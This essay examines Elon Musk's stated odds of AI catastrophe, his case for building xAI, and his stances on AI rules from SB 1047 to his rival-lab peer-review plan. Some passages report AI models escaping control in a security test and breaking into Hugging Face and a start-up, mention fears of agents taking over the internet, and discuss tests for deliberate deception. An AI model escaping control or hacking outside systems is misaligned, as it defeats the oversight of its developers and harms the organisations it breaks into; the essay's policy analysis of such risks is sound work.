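He has not explained how he arrives at the number, and the wide spread of estimates among specialists shows that there is no accepted method. Axios reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Musk's figure is best read as a rough statement that catastrophe is less likely than not but far too likely to ignore.

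Musk's estimates of "10% to 20%" in Riyadh, 20 percent with Rogan and "maybe 10" with Cruz a few weeks later therefore don't show a change of mind, because every number he has given falls within the range he took from Hinton. His timetable, however, has slipped. In Riyadh he expected AI to do anything a human can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined about three years after that, so by 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or by 2031. Both times, the event was four or five years away. If his estimate of the risk came from a model of how AI will develop, a delay like that would probably have changed it at least a little.

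### The reply to Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon said the people developing the technology sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

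Musk first accused Coxon of taking part in a "psy op", a psychological operation, and said the resignation seemed "like a setup", according to Legum. He soon changed his tone, noting that he had warned about AI for years, and broadly accepted odds of about one in ten that AI would cause human extinction. Legum links to that post but doesn't quote the estimate, so this is the least exact entry in the table.

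Others shared Musk's suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how some people took Hubinger's post for deliberate fear marketing, with Anthropic weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Coxon had left two months before his equity would have vested and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The charge was also strange coming from Musk, who had told Cruz eighteen months earlier that the chance of annihilation might be 20 percent, possibly within five years. He could question Coxon's motives, but since he was building AI himself and shared the fear, he could hardly object to the claim that people who build AI think it might kill everyone.

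One in ten is half the figure he gave Rogan. The drop probably doesn't mean he had become less worried, because he was agreeing with a number already under discussion, as he had with Hinton's in 2024.

### Why he builds anyway

In July 2023 Musk said he would pause AI if he could. Three years later he told Minton Beddoes that he saw no way to stop "this incredible momentum of AI and robots". He added that he sometimes thought "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome was so good. He predicted that within about five years AI would do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". He also predicted that by 2036, barring a world war, humanity would be in an "age of amazing abundance" where anyone can have anything they can think of. In his remarks in Fortune (2026), he said money would no longer matter by then.

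In his stop-button remark, Musk compared having AI with never having it, whereas the letter he signed in 2023 called for a delay to make the technology safer. Someone who expects great benefits from AI has more reason to want it to arrive safely. If waiting a few years cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10, people would lose a few years of abundance but be more likely to get the rest.

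Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. According to the transcript, he answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." But Musk is one of the people building AI, and the others exposed to the risk never agreed to it. He also said that "in the long run, we're all dead" and that the universe will end in heat death, so what matters is the journey. In September he was still joking that we will all die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, though Minton Beddoes had already given the obvious reply that ten years is not very long.

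He explained his own role in the race with some regret. He said he had long stayed out of AI, except to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. But since "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", he could "just sort of be sad about it or join the club". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) notes that he gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped control in a security test and hacked a start-up.

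Curiosity is another reason Musk keeps building. Launching Grok 4 in July 2025, he called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying". He thought the resulting intelligence would most likely be good for humanity, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This candid remark is hard to square with caution, since anyone who wants to see superintelligence in their own lifetime has a personal reason to want it soon.

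None of this so far is an argument that xAI makes anyone safer. Musk's fatalism explains why he stopped asking for a pause, but he could still stay out of the AI race even if he can't stop it.

Musk came closer to a safety argument under oath. TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’* quotes him as saying in his testimony against OpenAI, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe." On 28 April 2026, the first day of that testimony, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", with *Terminator* as his example of the bad outcome and *Star Trek* of the good one (Roytburg, 2026). He said he had "extreme concerns" and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). These warnings helped his case, which depended on his having founded OpenAI for the public good. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers,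 eventually cut him off, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough" (SFist, 2026).

In August Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and so SpaceX has to build it before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays this from The Information and objects that if nobody can control the result, it makes no difference who builds it first. But it matters a great deal who the builder is if choosing a superintelligence's values is the last chance to influence it, and Musk thinks a truth-seeking AI would want to keep humans around. His argument for building therefore depends entirely on that theory being right and on xAI being able to build such an AI.

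### Does xAI raise or lower the risk?

Musk's estimate is of the risk of AI catastrophe worldwide. Whether his company helps depends on how much it changes that risk, which he hasn't estimated.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without xAI. Musk has a safety reason to build if xAI's presence lowers the risk to 19 percent, and a safety reason to stop if it intensifies the race and raises the risk to 21 percent. If catastrophe means extinction, each percentage point equals 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The 80 percent chance of a good outcome doesn't strengthen his case for building, because he believes that AI, and the abundance it would bring, is coming with or without him.

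The 19 percent figure might arise if xAI has one chance in ten of building the first superintelligence, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe instead of a rival's 20. The total risk is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 percent, compared with 20 percent without xAI. But if competition from xAI makes the other companies hurry, and the risk from their systems rises to 22.2 percent, the total becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 22.2, or about 21 percent. So even if Musk's AI would be twice as safe, xAI reduces the total risk only if it adds less than about 1.1 points to the risk from its rivals' systems.

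Some arguments support the lower number. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies would be racing anyway, so one more entrant may change their pace very little. Owning a lab also gives Musk standing to propose, as he did in the Economist interview, that rivals review each other's models before release. And he told Cruz that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, though that preference is about who owns the robots and would not reduce the harm they do.

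Part of the case for the higher number came from Stuart Russell, a witness called by Musk's lawyers, who said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI is itself threatening humanity, according to SecurityWeek. Musk has also tried starting a safer AI company before, when he helped found OpenAI to compete with Google. Anthropic's founders later came out of OpenAI, and he now calls Anthropic the leader in the field. He says these steps "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He can't defend building another AI company by saying that progress is inevitable, because if one more company makes no difference to the pace, OpenAI could not have made one either. Legum notes that SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, which directly helps a rival.

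The evidence favours the higher number, although nobody can say by how much. Musk himself has described how a company founded as a safeguard sped up the race, and Grok's record so far gives little reason to think xAI's systems would be only half as dangerous as anyone else's.

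## Which AI rules has Musk backed or opposed since 2024?

### SB 1047

Musk gave his clearest endorsement of a binding AI law on 26 August 2024, when he backed California's SB 1047 days before the legislature's final vote. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which no model on the market was then known to have done. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

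Musk wrote on X that California should "probably" pass its AI safety bill, though it was "a tough call" and would upset some people. He argued that governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, called him a powerful voice arriving "at a critical juncture". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle frontier AI and that a state law would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic, which had won amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

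Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of principle than his signature on the pause letter because the bill, unlike the letter's ceiling, would have cost his own company money and exposed it to lawsuits. xAI was filling a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs, enough to take its next model past the bill's threshold. Leaving California wouldn't have exempted the company, because the bill applied to developers who did business in the state wherever they were based. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, however, and the bill might have appealed to him solely because it would burden a rival that disliked it.

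Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

### The Trump administration and the states

Musk funded and campaigned for Donald Trump, and when Trump won the presidency in November 2024, some safety advocates saw a chance to influence his AI policy through Musk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute cited Musk's support for SB 1047 as a sign that he still cared about AI safety, and hoped he would persuade Trump to adopt safety standards.

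On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He also created the Department of Government Efficiency that day, the cost-cutting drive that Musk led until the end of May. Musk may have discussed the order in private, but his best-known remarks on AI from those months, to Joe Rogan and Ted Cruz, were about the odds of catastrophe, not policy.

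In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination", but his complaint was about government spending. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Musk's position on either the provision or the order is not established.

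At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk if he had ever posted on X about AI regulation. Musk did not know off the top of his head, according to techyes' *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026). He had posted there about SB 1047. Savitt also doubted that Musk had spoken to Barack Obama about AI safety, and asked whether any press report or White House statement confirmed it.

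### The European code

xAI had to take a position of its own in July 2025, when the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess their models for severe risks, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and report serious incidents.

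OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". xAI still had to meet the Act's copyright and transparency requirements, and had to show in some other way that it did.

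xAI has accepted some rules on catastrophic risks but fought rules on training data. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law requiring AI developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. This split fits Musk's view that oversight is for dangers to the public. It also fits xAI's interest in not disclosing details of the enormous amounts of other people's text it trains on.

### The peer-review proposal

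Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly endorsed a proposal for a "Frontier AI Standards Body", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the body on 14 July 2026, when the industry was arguing over who should check frontier models before their release. Industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that its reviews would start out voluntary but could become binding. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

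Within a week, Musk described a looser arrangement in his Economist interview. He wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". He did not want to give officials the job because he thought it "quite difficult" for someone without deep technical understanding to know whether a company should release a model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Governments would step in only if companies failed to deal with serious concerns, according to Webull's *Elon Musk's Pitch for AI Firms To Peer Review Each Other's Models*. Musk wanted the system to start "immediately" and said even six months was a long time to wait.

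Musk could have supported both plans, since a standards body can hire the experts he thinks government lacks. But Hassabis's plan would have an institution that sells no models do the judging, whereas Musk's would leave it to the developer's competitors.

Musk filled in the details on 14 September, speaking by video to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. The fullest account is in the Chinese financial outlet 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026). The plan works like this:

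1. Every AI company already has a "test harness", a set of tests for whether a model will help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, or will deliberately deceive people.
2. Before release, a developer lets its rivals use the new model through an API, the interface by which outside programs send requests to a model. Each rival runs its own harness on it.
3. If the rivals find a danger and the developer doesn't fix it, they can announce that the release is unsafe.
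4. A developer that releases the model anyway faces heavy legal liability, which Musk expects to restrain it without any new law.

Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as participants, along with "three or four" leading Chinese companies, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He said the plan would work properly only if China took part, and suggested a deal with Beijing. He had held the same view at the time of Bletchley, but including China had become more urgent since an open Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached the frontier in July. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so testing it beforehand matters even more than it does for a closed one. 0dev's *Elon Musk Calls for Global AI Safety Collaboration*, an automated summary and so a weak source, adds that he wanted developers to report risks to both Washington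 and Beijing and that he opposed American bans on Chinese models.

### Would rivals catch the danger, and say so?

Musk's best argument for his plan is that a developer would not be the only one grading itself, but would "at least have competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm" (CNBC, quoted in Abdullahi 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). Suppose a company's own tests miss one dangerous flaw in five, and each of four rivals would catch half of the rest. If their misses are independent, only about one flaw in eighty gets through. In practice, the labs hire from the same small pool of researchers and use similar methods, so when one lab misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too. Even so, more testers with different tools should find more flaws.

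OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried a version of the idea. In August 2025 they published the results of testing each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Those models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they do not share unreleased models and that xAI isn't a member. Musk could have joined the forum without waiting for others to accept his larger plan.

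The obvious objection is that the testers have a conflict of interest. A company might exaggerate a danger to delay a rival's product, or keep quiet about one because the rival will soon be testing the company's own model. With fewer than ten participants, all releasing models every few months, silence could easily become the custom. Publishing every test result would make both kinds of dishonesty easier to spot, but in the reported remarks Musk proposed publicizing only problems that a developer had failed to fix.

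Early access also gives away commercial secrets. A competitor that can question a model for two weeks before launch learns the model's strengths and could use its answers as training data. American companies would be giving that advantage to Chinese companies, whose own models outsiders can often download anyway.

Musk relies on liability to stop a dangerous release. A public warning would help a victim prove in court that the developer knew of the danger, so this might work for a cyberattack or a poisoning. It can't work for extinction, the outcome Musk talks about most, because nobody would be left to sue. Liability would also be harder to use against a company in China, and a rival that raised a false alarm might be sued itself. The government remains as a last resort, but Musk named no agency or legal power that would stop a release, and the review scheme that Washington set up in August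 was voluntary.

Musk's plan also would not have caught the incident that made it topical. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the plan would have let competitors examine them. Catching that requires someone to monitor what happens inside the company, which testers who only have API access cannot do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to what is needed when he offered "third-party evaluators" the same kind of access as employees.

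Musk is right that few officials could evaluate a frontier model unaided. But he treats officials and competitors as the only options, and Hassabis and Amodei had both described outsiders who are neither. Fortune (2026) reports that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could bind every company at once and make a slowdown verifiable, because none of them could credibly slow down alone. Peer review would be useful within a system like that, but on its own it depends on companies punishing one another for things they may all be doing.

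东方财富网 and Aristegui Noticias report no acceptance or refusal from the companies Musk named. By then, Amodei and Sam Altman had committed to outside evaluators instead. Musk had said in July that he would put aside his quarrel with Altman if he had to: "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

### "Default legal" and "Dario is right"

On 1 September, between the two versions of his proposal, Musk argued against regulation in a video address to technology ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He said new technologies should be "default legal" rather than "default illegal" and that heavy regulation favours established companies over start-ups, according to *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation*, a video summary posted by SmokingJoe (2026). He singled out the European Union, whose policy he said "inhibits progress", as Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach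 to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports. The American hosts were making the same case, pressing members to set up no new AI regulators and to write new rules only for "novel considerations".

Most of the speech was about growth. Musk said AI could add 20 to 30 percent to the world economy, and that by the end of 2027 it would be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically moving things, according to the Chinese site 金融界's *科技巨头的G20* (2026). "Default legal" would be compatible with his worries if frontier models were an exception. He made that exception in 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak that superintelligence needed a referee and a phone app didn't. The reports of the speech mention no such exception, though AI was its main subject, so a minister who heard only this speech would have had no reason to think Musk wanted AI models checked before release.

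Eleven days later, in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn news coverage to extinction, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that his central demand was for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Besides outside evaluators, he wanted common safety standards, co-operation among companies in democratic countries and eventually a global agreement that included China. Altman endorsed pacing the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

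Murphy probably overstated Musk's position by counting him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), carrying a report by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, says Musk later clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk but did not accept the whole programme of slowing down and regulating. The report only paraphrases the clarification, so his exact wording is uncertain. But it is consistent with his appearance at the All-In Summit two days after the post, where he promoted tests that companies could start at once, with no slowdown and no new regulator.

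He also used that appearance to mock his competitors. He said people should believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous, but he found it absurd for a company to speak of a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. He did credit Anthropic with putting more thought into safety than OpenAI. The joke was a little unfair to OpenAI, since Altman had said the company would not go public in 2026, partly for safety reasons. It applied better to Musk, who had been giving odds of 10 to 20 percent for two years and whose company SpaceX was already trading on the Nasdaq in July.

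### Trump's answer and the subscribers' lawsuit

Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. He told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

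The commentator Aldo Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. Musk was still talking about AI safety, and gave his All-In talk on the day of Trump's second attack. But peer review required nothing of Trump, and Musk could promote it without contradicting him.

On 18 September subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was a defendant even though he had reportedly disowned the slowdown. The suit also exposes a weakness in his own peer-review plan, which he had presented as needing no new law. Under that plan, the same companies would hold regular private calls, get early access to one another's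 products and have a say in whether they are fit to launch. If public posts are enough for customers to sue over, these arrangements would give future plaintiffs far more evidence. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, and peer review would probably need one too.
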